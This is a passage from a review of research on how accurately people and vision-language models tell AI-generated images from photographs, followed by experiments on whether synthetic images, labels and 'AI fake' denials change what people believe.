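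Three other experiments tested later models. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) ran each prompt several times in Midjourney v7 and chose the most realistic results. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to recreate 70 real portraits. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compared six generators on the kind of picture people submit as evidence in small disputes, such as a dented car or a spoiled meal.

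| Study | Date of images | People | Pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | 2024 | Over 12,500 (about 287,000 judgements) | People, landscapes, objects | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues | 2024 | 37,568 (about 540,000 judgements) | People, alone and in groups | 76% on synthetic images, 74% on photographs |
| Pavão | 2025 | 165 | Men and women, hard cases only | 54% |
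| Kim and Kim | July 2025 | 1,664 | Portraits | 85.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 136 | Damaged goods, receipts, deliveries | 64.8% |

These percentages are hard to compare directly. About 68 per cent of the images that players saw in Microsoft's quiz were synthetic, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68 per cent, more than the average player.

### Sensitivity and bias

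Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, separates two things that a percentage mixes together. Sensitivity is how well viewers tell the two kinds of picture apart. Bias is their general readiness to answer "fake", whatever they are looking at. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H, which is the share of synthetic images that viewers call fake, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of real photographs that they call fake:

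d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when viewers call photographs fake as often as they call synthetic images fake. Bias, c, is 0 for viewers who lean neither way and negative for those who lean towards answering "fake".

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people called 65.4 per cent of the synthetic images fake, but also 35.8 per cent of the photographs. The two z values are about 0.40 and −0.36, so d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, is about 0.76. Their bias towards answering "fake" or "real" was practically zero (about −0.02). They made both kinds of mistake about equally often, so telling them to be more suspicious, or less so, would not have raised their score.

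Applying the same calculation to the overall rates in the other experiments gives a d′ of about 0.2 for Pavão's viewers, 0.6 for the quiz players and 1.3 for Kamali and colleagues' participants. Kim and Kim's participants reach about 2.1 if they were equally accurate on both kinds of picture. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) puts people in their twenties at 2.4 on portraits, though the best software now does better. Better generators explain only part of the gap between 0.2 and 2.4.

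### Why the scores differ

Images from some generators are easier to recognise as synthetic than images from others of the same date. In Kim and Kim's experiment, participants using phones recognised 88.3 per cent of the Imagen 3 portraits as synthetic, but 79.9 per cent of those from ChatGPT-4o.

Faces from newer generators are not always harder to recognise as synthetic. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. People judging single images were correct about 89 per cent of the time when the synthetic faces came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model from 2024. Accuracy was about 78 per cent with OpenAI's image generator in GPT-5, and only 57 per cent with StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), the dominant type of model before diffusion.

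The likely reason is style. Guo and colleagues found that over half of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 looked too perfect. They never saw this fault in the StyleGAN faces, whose errors were smaller and more local. The quiz players also got GAN faces wrong more often than right, and Roca and colleagues point out that these generators learned from amateur-looking pictures. StyleGAN2 face generators can't produce scenes such as a riot, but an operator could ask a modern model for a dull snapshot or fine-tune it on such pictures. Kamali and colleagues did something similar, using LoRA files to add wrinkles and make Stable Diffusion's pictures look like phone photos.

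Synthetic images are also much harder to recognise when someone has selected the best ones. Kamali and colleagues reused the prompts behind 39 of their chosen images to generate 482 more, and kept them all. The chosen images were harder to recognise than 84 per cent of the new ones. On average, selection lowered viewers' accuracy by 17 percentage points for Stable Diffusion, 19 for Firefly and 8 for Midjourney. The effect reached 31 points for the images that had fooled the most people, but an operator choosing by eye could not know beforehand which images those would be, so the averages are a better guide to what to expect.

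Pavão's score of 54 per cent therefore applies to Midjourney images that a person picked as the best. Pavão defends this selection by arguing that people who post synthetic portraits online also pick their best ones. That is reasonable for an operator who needs one good picture, but someone posting thousands of images has no time to choose. Kamali and colleagues concluded that selection was a bottleneck for producing convincing fakes in bulk.

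Roca and colleagues' players did best on people and worst on landscapes, both natural and urban, and *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) reported that viewers recognised synthetic portraits more easily than other synthetic images. This may be because people are very good at noticing odd faces, which an empty street doesn't have. Kamali and colleagues found portraits slightly harder, with viewers catching 73 per cent of portraits and 77 per cent of full-length figures. This is compatible with the other findings because all of Kamali and colleagues' pictures showed people. A full-length figure has hands, shoes and a setting that can go wrong, while a portrait often has a blurred background.

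The 85 per cent that Kim and Kim measured on portraits is probably too optimistic for influence operations, which often need pictures of places and events. Inpainted pictures may be even harder to recognise. Roca and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to replace one object in each of a set of real photographs, leaving most of each picture unchanged, and players recognised fewer than half of the results.

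The choice of real photographs affects participants' scores as much as the choice of fakes. Kim and Kim used a collection of Flickr portraits, as did Guo and colleagues. Many of these portraits are ordinary snapshots, and an over-polished synthetic face stands out next to them. Pavão took photographs from a large web collection and filtered them for quality. At least one caption describes a fashion runway, and a professional photograph of a model may look more synthetic than a synthetic image does.

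In the quiz, only three of about a thousand images fooled more than 80 per cent of players, and all three were real photographs from the United States national archives. Just 12.6 per cent of players recognised the most misleading one as real. It showed American troops in Afghanistan in strange light, with a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter.

Accuracy also varies with the viewer's age and device. Kim and Kim's participants scored 3.65 points higher on computers than on phones. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 points with each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65, compared with about 9 points over the same range on computers. People chose their own device and few older people used a computer, so the screen may not fully explain these differences. A larger picture also doesn't guarantee success. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable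 from real photographs*, participants could not use phones and saw faces large enough to inspect, yet they could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs, and knowing the celebrity's face helped only a little.

People recognise synthetic images more accurately when they have longer to look, at least with images from 2024. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on synthetic images rose from 72 per cent after one second to 77 per cent after five and 82 per cent after twenty. Experiments where people set their own pace had conflicting results. In Pavão's, slower answers were more accurate, while in Tan and colleagues', the slowest answers were the least accurate, presumably because people linger over images they can't work out. Kamali and colleagues' result is more trustworthy because they varied the display time at random.

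Training can also help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts half an hour of instruction, again with images from 2024. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, mainly because they mistook fewer photographs for AI-generated images.

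Training people to spot synthetic images has to suit the generator. Guo and colleagues taught one group to look for faults particular to GPT-5's faces, and the group's accuracy on single images rose from 82 to 94 per cent. A general course covering all five generators made no real difference for GPT-5 and lowered accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88 to 81 per cent. People who see a suspicious picture online rarely know which model might have made it.

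### Six generators compared

Tan and colleagues' experiment has few participants, but it is the most useful of the five for judging recent models because it gave them all the same task. The team collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. They excluded staged pictures and looked for ones with poor lighting, motion blur and bad framing. GPT-4o then described each photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it, including its flaws. Each of the six generators made one image from each prompt, and the team used all 1,200 results.

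Each participant judged ten photographs and ten synthetic images. The pictures were at most 450 pixels high and participants could not zoom in, which is roughly how an employee handling refund claims might see them. Participants answered "unsure" about 5 per cent of the time, and the scores exclude those answers.

| Generator | Developer | Downloadable weights | Caught by people | d′ | Caught by four vision-language models (average) |
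|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Google | No | 48.5% | 0.33 | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | Black Forest Labs | No | 51.0% | 0.39 | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | No | 52.5% | 0.43 | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | Google | No | 62.4% | 0.68 | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | Tencent | Yes | 83.1% | 1.32 | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | Alibaba | No | 93.0% | 1.84 | 97.6% |

(The d′ values combine each generator's hit rate with the overall false-alarm rate of 35.8 per cent.)

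Viewers could still see something wrong with the best synthetic images, though not reliably. They called 48.5 per cent of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's images fake, compared with 35.8 per cent of real photographs. With roughly 220 judgements for each generator, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be luck. Tan and colleagues describe the results for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as indistinguishable from chance because they are so close to 50 per cent. This slightly overstates the viewers' failure, since they would have called only about 36 per cent of Gemini's images fake if those images had looked exactly like photographs to them.

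People caught 71 per cent of the synthetic images of receipts, the third-highest rate among the ten categories, but they also called 51 per cent of the real ones fake. Those who wrongly rejected a real receipt pointed to creases, warped paper and crooked text, all of which are normal on a receipt that has been carried in a pocket. Advice to watch for odd lettering would do little to help with receipts, because people are already too suspicious of it. With damaged electronics, by contrast, people accepted most of the real photographs but missed 43 per cent of the fakes.

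The participants had some idea of when they were right. They were correct about 30 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82 per cent when they rated it at 7.

### Whether open models lag

People recognized images from Hunyuan-Image-3.0 and Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic far more often than images from the other models. Both come from companies known for releasing their models' weights, but the comparison includes only one model that anyone can download, so it is weak evidence that open models are well behind hosted ones.

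Tan and colleagues call Flux-2-Max an open-weight model, which appears to be a mistake. Black Forest Labs' announcement of the model family, *FLUX.2* (2025), offers weights for the [dev] version and promises them for a smaller version, [klein], while other versions run only as services. The [max] version came later. The model guide at rgb.ir lists open weights for [klein] and [dev] only, and Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [max]* page offers [max] as a "proxied" model, meaning Cloudflare passes requests to another company's service. Flux-2-Max performed level with the best hosted models in the experiment, but because it is itself hosted, this result is not direct evidence about open models.

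Qwen-Image-Plus is also hosted, and Alibaba Cloud charges for it by the image. Its *qwen-image-plus* page describes the January 2026 version as a faster model distilled from Qwen-Image-Max, which means that Alibaba trained it to imitate the slower model. The version Alibaba Cloud released for download was the original Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters. Qwen-Image-Plus belongs to the same family, but its score of 93 per cent may partly reflect compromises made for speed.

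The remaining model, Hunyuan-Image-3.0, has open weights, according to Wu and colleagues' survey. Several details of the experiment may have put it at a disadvantage. The model cut off prompts after 1,024 characters, which could have removed some of the requested flaws, and an automatic feature rewrote its prompts. It also put a visible watermark on each image, so the team masked the bottom 8 per cent of its pictures but not of any others, which some participants may have noticed. Participants wrote 98 per cent of their reasons in Chinese, so many of them may have seen more pictures from Tencent's and Alibaba's models than people elsewhere have. Tan and colleagues did not test for this.

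Using one image per prompt makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the selection, repairs and fine-tuning that an open model allows. If selection alone helped Hunyuan-Image-3.0 as much as it helped Stable Diffusion in 2024, people would recognise about 66 per cent of its images as synthetic instead of 83. This is a rough guess, since nobody has measured the effect for the newer model.

The experiment also did not include important open releases. According to the code page for *FLUX.2*, Black Forest Labs published the weights of the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025 and followed with the [klein] models in January 2026. The open models of autumn 2026, such as Qwen-Image-2.1 and Ideogram 4.0, did not yet exist. Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with open models lagging behind hosted ones, since people recognised Stable Diffusion 3.5's faces more easily than GPT-5's,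 but that compares an open model from 2024 with a hosted one from 2025.

So some lag in late 2025 is plausible, but its size in late 2026 is unknown. Hosted models have also changed. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, two models that none of the five main experiments covered.

### Vision-language models on the same pictures

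Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 pictures to four vision-language models, which are language models that accept images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None of the four called any real photograph fake. But on average they caught 44 per cent of the synthetic images, compared with 65 per cent for people. The models caught just 5.9 per cent of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

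The models' strong bias towards answering "real" explains much of this. To measure sensitivity separately from bias, Tan and colleagues combined each model's answer and confidence into a score for how synthetic an image looked. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image above a photograph 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people. Three of the four models beat people on this measure, so a lower threshold for answering "fake" would have made them more useful.

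Asking several models does not help much, because they make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 39 per cent of the synthetic images. If their errors had been independent, this overlap would have been only about 10 per cent. People made different errors, partly because they considered whether a scene made sense. All four models accepted as a photograph, with high confidence, a synthetic picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, but one participant objected that nobody would serve burnt food that way. Even so, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15 per cent of the images.

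Three programs built to detect synthetic images did even worse, catching 0, 1 and 9 per cent of them. They use methods published between 2020 and 2023, before any of these generators existed.

### When fakes are rare

In most of these experiments, half of the pictures were synthetic. The share is probably much lower in many places online, so viewers with the same skill would more often be wrong when they judged a picture to be synthetic.

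If 1 image in 20 were synthetic and people judged 1,000 images as accurately as Tan and colleagues' participants did, they would call 65.4 per cent of the 50 synthetic images fake, or about 33. They would also call 35.8 per cent of the 950 photographs fake, or about 340. About 9 per cent of the 373 images they called fake would be synthetic, compared with 5 per cent if they picked images at random.

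People who expect few fakes would probably call fewer pictures fake, but if their sensitivity stayed at 0.76, they would also catch fewer fakes. If they called only 5 per cent of photographs fake, their hit rate would fall to about 19 per cent. They would catch 9 of the 50 synthetic images and miss 41. They would also wrongly call about 48 photographs fake, so about one in six of the pictures they called fake would be synthetic.

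More accurate viewers would do better, but most of their accusations would still be wrong. Viewers who were right 85.2 per cent of the time on both kinds of picture, about the level of Kim and Kim's participants, would call 183 of the 1,000 images fake, and only 23 per cent of those would be fake. The vision-language models' caution therefore looks more sensible. They raised no false alarms on 200 photographs, which can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent, but even at that rate about 61 per cent of their accusations would be correct. They would still miss more than half of the fakes.

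Mistaking real photographs for synthetic images may matter as much for manipulation as mistaking synthetic images for real photographs. If a third of viewers are ready to call real photographs fake, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of an atrocity does not need a good image generator.

### What the tests leave out

Participants in these experiments knew they had to pick out the fake pictures, which probably improved their scores. In one experiment described in the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, telling people to expect synthetic faces made some of their judgements more accurate. Expecting fakes can also make people too suspicious. Kamali and colleagues' participants called 63 per cent of images fake at first, and became less suspicious after seeing a few more.

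People scrolling through a feed get no such warning. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, far longer than people spend on most pictures online, and Pavão expected accuracy to be lower at scrolling speed. But viewing time may matter less than whether people are looking for fakes. Kamali and colleagues' participants, who were looking for them, were still right 72 per cent of the time after a single second. People who are looking for something else can miss even gross errors. In *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people*, Arryn Robbins (2025) described synthetic pictures of tiny homes with staircases that led nowhere and sinks inside other sinks, and observed that commenters admired the design and rarely mentioned the errors.

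In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were consistently less accurate at telling synthetic images from photographs when the images had been sent online or re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. Compression removes fine detail that might have shown an image to be synthetic. An operator can exploit this by posting a small, blurry copy, which also looks more like something filmed in a hurry.

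The tests also show images without a caption or a sender. A caption can expose a fake by naming a place where the weather was different that day, or make a mediocre picture convincing by linking it to a real event. People may accept a picture from a friend without looking closely but reject the same picture from a political opponent. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger. They also count "real" as the correct answer for every photograph, so someone who took a photograph of an old flood as evidence of a new one would still be marked correct.

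The five main experiments measured whether people could classify pictures, but not what they went on to believe about the people and events shown, so they do not show whether being fooled changes those beliefs. A person may mistake a synthetic picture of a crowded rally for a photograph and think no better of the candidate, or recognise the picture of the caged children as synthetic and still be disgusted with the public figure it implicates.

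## Arguments and experiments on whether synthetic images change beliefs

In July 2022, a few weeks before Stable Diffusion's public release, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that promotes democracy, interviewed eight experts about text-to-image models. In *Text-to-Image Generation and its Disinformation Potential*, Böswald and Almeida Saab (2022) used the interviews to warn that these models could give a false story apparent proof by showing an event that never happened, even from several angles. Older methods of manipulation needed an existing photograph or recording to distort.

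The experts didn't expect this to happen soon. Influence operations have to react quickly, and convincing images still took time and skill to make. The models also made absurd mistakes. Cropped, edited or miscaptioned pictures already worked, so operators had little reason to try anything harder. Most of the experts thought the threat would depend on how much effort synthetic images took, because manipulators would choose the easiest method that gave a believable result.

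The warning assumes that some false stories fail for lack of visual evidence, that synthetic images can supply it, and that operators will switch to generators once these are cheap and good enough. Generators have since become cheap. Evidence that synthetic images don't make false stories more believable, or that operators still use old photographs, would now count against the warning.

### Demand, attention and quality

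Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. Simon and Altay updated the argument after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). Their main premise is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them and seeks them out, often because its members distrust institutions or are strong partisans. More supply would therefore change little unless people wanted false stories and couldn't find any.

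People's attention is also limited. A picture has no effect until somebody sees it, and although image generators lower the cost of producing pictures, they don't make it less expensive to reach an audience.

Photoshop has long allowed convincing forgeries, but many producers of misinformation use cruder material. Simon and Altay think this is because the audience mainly wants support for a story it already likes. Realism can even make a picture less effective, since a polished picture may look less authentic and a plausible one less striking. They also think the source matters more than the quality, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user.

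The argument's weak point is its inference from what forgers chose in the past. Good forgeries used to take skill and hours of work. If that is why forgers used crude pictures, their choice is little evidence of what they would do now that a home computer can make a picture in half a minute.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argued that people see far more reliable content than false content, and that for misinformation to outweigh reliable information, generative AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable information. But many harms don't require misinformation to outweigh reliable information. A fabricated picture of a bank on fire could start a panic among people who otherwise read accurate news.

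Persuasion is hard even for professionals. Simon and Altay cite an American field study in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. This is good evidence that votes are hard to change, but beliefs about events are easier to change. Fact-checks, for example, reliably correct false beliefs but hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. A fake photograph might likewise convince many people that a minister had been arrested and change few votes, but the false belief may be enough for someone who wants to start a riot.

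The demand-side argument relies mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with strong news media. Simon and Altay also allow that generated content could matter more where little other information is available. This exception seems important because other information can be scarce anywhere in the first hours after an explosion.

The argument would be weaker if better pictures brought false stories to people who had not gone looking for them, or if a better picture substantially raised belief while the story and source stayed the same.

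Some critics object mainly to the optimism that followed the 2024 elections. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned against "a false sense of security" in mid-2024. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, wrote that the absence of catastrophe "should not be mistaken for stability". They are right that one election year tells us little about later tools. But Simon and Altay's argument would hold even for perfect pictures if demand and attention are the real limits.

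### Old photographs with new captions

A recontextualised image takes less effort to make than a synthetic one, and it looks real because it was taken with a camera. For *The visual nature of information warfare*, Hameleers collected visual disinformation about armed conflicts from several international fact-checking databases. Most of it was existing footage with a false date or place, or fiction passed off as fact. The databases may overrepresent such material, because fact-checkers can trace reused pictures more easily than generated ones.

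Reused material can also be made to look as if it came from a trusted source. Böswald and Almeida Saab describe a video from April 2022 that combined real images of a bombed railway station in Kramatorsk, Ukraine, with the BBC's logo, and blamed Ukrainian forces for the attack. Its makers didn't need an image generator, but the case casts some doubt on Simon and Altay's claim that generative AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy. A model that renders lettering well could produce a fake BBC page in seconds, and some people would believe it before they saw a denial.

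Recontextualising a photograph only works if a suitable one exists. Pictures of floods, crowds and ruined streets are easy to find, but there may be no photograph of a particular minister accepting an envelope of cash. Recontextualised images therefore work best as a substitute for generated ones when the scene is generic. For an invented act by a recognisable person, the older alternative is photo editing, which takes more skill.

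### Pictures that prove nothing

A picture can affect whether people believe a claim even when it provides no evidence about it. In experiments published in 2012, Eryn Newman and colleagues asked people to judge quickly whether famous people were alive or dead. Some names appeared with a photograph of the person that gave no clue to the answer. People who saw a photograph were more likely to accept the claim they were given, whether it was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. The likely reason is that a photograph makes a claim easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign that the claim is true. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect.

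If this carries over to online misinformation, pictures make false stories more believable, but their realism matters less than the early warning implied. Even an ordinary portrait of a politician, made without an image generator, could make a false claim about that politician seem truer.

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 20 Midjourney images with false headlines and 20 real photographs with true ones. The headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, but not politics or health. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each picture was and how much evidence it gave for the headline, and later how much they believed the headline.

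For false headlines, each extra point in a picture's realism rating was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point in its evidence rating with 0.29 points more. If the other ratings were equal, a picture rated 8 for realism would be associated with 1.8 points more belief than one rated 3. That is a large difference, since average belief was 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones.

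These results count against the view that quality adds little, but they are correlations, because Guo, Zhong and Hu did not show the same headline with better and worse versions of a picture. Someone who thinks a whale could never swim up a river will probably find both the picture and the headline unconvincing. No group saw the false headlines without pictures or with real photographs, so the experiment does not show how much the synthetic images added to belief.

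After participants read corrections of the false headlines, their average belief in those headlines fell to 2.13, and the realism of the image no longer predicted belief. A more realistic image therefore did not make a story harder to correct, but outside an experiment many people who see the image never see the correction.

### Synthetic images compared with text

There are theoretical reasons to expect pictures to persuade better than words. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* cites older research that people process images faster than text and that images influence them for longer. *Beyond Credibility* discusses the "realism heuristic", the idea that people judge pictures and video to be truer to life than text because these contain more sensory detail.

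Few experiments isolate the effect of AI-generated still images. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) comes closest. In December 2023, 982 Americans saw mock news articles containing two false claims. One was about a missile strike on MH370, the Malaysia Airlines flight that disappeared in 2014, and the other about a peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky. Participants saw text alone, an AI-generated still image, or a real video taken out of context.

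For MH370, all three formats were about equally credible. For Ukraine, people found the old but real video more credible than the text or the AI image. The AI images had no clear advantage over text on either topic. Fact-checks lowered credibility by about the same amount in every format.

This supports the demand-side argument only weakly. Hameleers and van der Meer divided their participants among nine groups, or about 110 people in each if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, they could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about the size of effect that other experiments on online disinformation find. The images also came from 2023, when convincing photorealism was still hard to produce. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with images from 2026.

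*Artificial Intelligence and Security in the Age of Realfakes* (Kabała, 2026) compared photographs with more and less obvious fakes. The 217 respondents, recruited through Polish Facebook groups, rated six images of each kind from 1 to 5.

| Kind of image | Looks authentic | Would share | Seems risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.29 | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| DALL-E images | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.51 |
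| Images in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio | 2.57 | 1.77 | 3.11 |

The photographs scored almost three points higher than the DALL-E images for authenticity, but only 0.6 points higher for willingness to share. Respondents were reluctant to share even the photographs, so looking real is not enough to make a picture spread. But the evidence is weak, because more than half of the respondents were under 25 and everyone saw the images in the same order. Kabała also did not measure whether respondents believed any claim.

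These experiments mostly showed each picture once or a few times, while an operator can post the same one for weeks. American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes an experiment in which AI-generated images seemed more real to people who had seen them before. That would give an operator a reason to repeat a picture even if it failed to convince people at first. Simon and Altay doubt that such effects matter much outside the laboratory. They note that the effect of repetition on written claims disappears when people distrust the source.

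### Labels on synthetic images

Researchers can also test how much a synthetic picture contributes to belief by labeling it as AI-generated. If people's belief in a false claim depends on the picture, the label should weaken that belief.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested this in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw a social media post, either labeled or unlabeled, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the claim the image implied.

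| Label on the post | Date | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| False, according to fact-checkers | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.34 |
| Digitally altered and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.28 |

All the labels reduced belief, but the plain "AI-generated" label had the smallest effect of those listed. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a change of −0.14 would move the average person from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th.

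The change may have been this small for several reasons. Many participants may already have doubted the posts, or may have forgotten the label by the time they answered. Others may have believed the claim for reasons unrelated to the picture, as Simon and Altay would expect. The experiments can't separate these explanations, since no group saw the claims without images.

Labels affected sharing even less, reducing people's stated willingness to share a post by an average of 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. A label that only identified the image as AI-generated made little difference.

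All the posts in those experiments were misleading, so they could not show how labels affect belief in true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people, pairing true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Labels again lowered belief in false claims with AI images, but they also lowered belief in true ones. People were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images when other images carried labels.

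This last effect helps anyone using recontextualised photographs, because people who expect fakes to carry labels may take an unlabelled picture as genuine evidence. Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would not solve this problem, because an old photograph with a false caption is not synthetic. The side effect matters in practice because the European Union and China already have laws that require labels on synthetic content.

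Advice about spotting AI images has a similar drawback, since it can reduce belief in real headlines as well as in false stories with AI images. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, found this effect for both specific and general tips, though specific tips were better at helping people separate true from false headlines.

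Experiments have produced differing results. The Debrief reported on one with more than 400 people in which an AI label made misinformation in science posts seem more credible and correct information seem less credible. This may be because some people think AI is knowledgeable about science, a belief that would do little to make a picture of a riot more credible.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught in a compromising photograph can falsely claim that AI made it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. It depends on people knowing that convincing fakes are possible, so a liar can benefit from image generators without using one.

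*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. When dismissing it, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

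The two experiments that included video gave these changes in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response:

| Evidence of the scandal | Denial stressing uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

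Denying the scandal helped the politician when people had read about it, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32 and 34 per cent of those who also read a denial.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that a denial's success depends mainly on partisanship and existing trust in the politician, and that liars managed well enough before AI. Schiff and colleagues' results only partly fit the claim about partisanship. Denials that blamed opponents worked best on members of the politician's own party, raising support by 0.28 standard deviations, but also raised it by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

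The second half of the argument has better support. In another of the experiments, calling a story misinformation worked better than apologising, but a simple denial may have worked just as well. Much of the dividend may therefore come from the denial itself, and mentioning fakes may add little.

It is also unclear whether denials work by changing what people believe. In the experiment that asked about belief most clearly, 44 per cent of participants believed the politician had made the remark when there was no response, compared with 35 or 36 per cent after a denial. In the earlier experiments, support rose without a clear change in belief. Some people may simply have liked a politician who fought back. The denials did not reduce trust in the media, which was already low. In a further test, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could remove the politician's gain in support.

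None of the five experiments used still photographs. A photograph is probably harder to deny than a written report and easier to deny than a video, but nobody has tested where it falls between them. The video results may also be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes (AI-made fakes, usually of a real person) fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent in its repeat less than two years later. The experiments ended just as image generators were becoming widely known.

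People can dismiss a real photograph without blaming AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. He was referring to recontextualised images, which were common long before diffusion models. People have since dismissed pictures of real atrocities in Iran as AI-generated. One advantage of this claim for a liar is that they don't have to produce an older original.

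### Pictures that people know are fake

The Swiss team argued that a shocking picture can move people even if they then realise it is synthetic. Ridicule and group loyalty may not depend on people believing the picture either. Ridicule makes a person look weak, greedy or absurd, and need not make a claim that anyone could check. Group loyalty gives people a reason to share a picture that attacks the other side, whether or not it is accurate.

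Simon and Altay call memes and images of this kind "soft propaganda" and compare them to political cartoons and posters. They accept that AI makes such material more efficient to produce but see nothing fundamentally new in it. This is probably right, and it means that soft propaganda doesn't need photographic quality. The cartoons that open models easily produced in the Swiss trial would work as well as images made in 2026.

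The most direct evidence that doubted images can still have an effect comes from video. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment with 802 participants on three kinds of misleading video, all showing the same politician and the same false message. The deepfake and a crudely edited version both received low credibility ratings, but both left viewers with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their view of the politician. However, these ratings are averages, so a minority who believed the videos could have produced the whole effect.

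Limited evidence suggests that still images don't help propagandists provoke stronger emotions. Hameleers and van der Meer found that text, AI images and out-of-context video produced similar emotional reactions. Their mock articles resembled ordinary news, so the result may not apply to a picture designed to shock, such as the Swiss team's picture of caged children.

Group loyalty has some indirect support. After the 2024 European elections, Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese surveyed 2,894 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. Respondents accepted politicians' use of AI to create disinformation when it concerned important issues and matched what they already believed. This shows what people will excuse, but not what changes their minds. Wittenberg and colleagues found that "AI-generated" labels had a small effect on willingness to share, which also fits the idea that many people share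 pictures for reasons other than accuracy, but they did not ask participants for their reasons.

Ridicule may be the most common political use of obvious fakes, but no experiment seems to have tested its effect using synthetic still images. A researcher could easily generate a cartoon of a politician with an open model, show it to one group, give another group the same insult in words, and ask both groups for their opinion of the politician a week later.

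## Counts of synthetic images on social platforms

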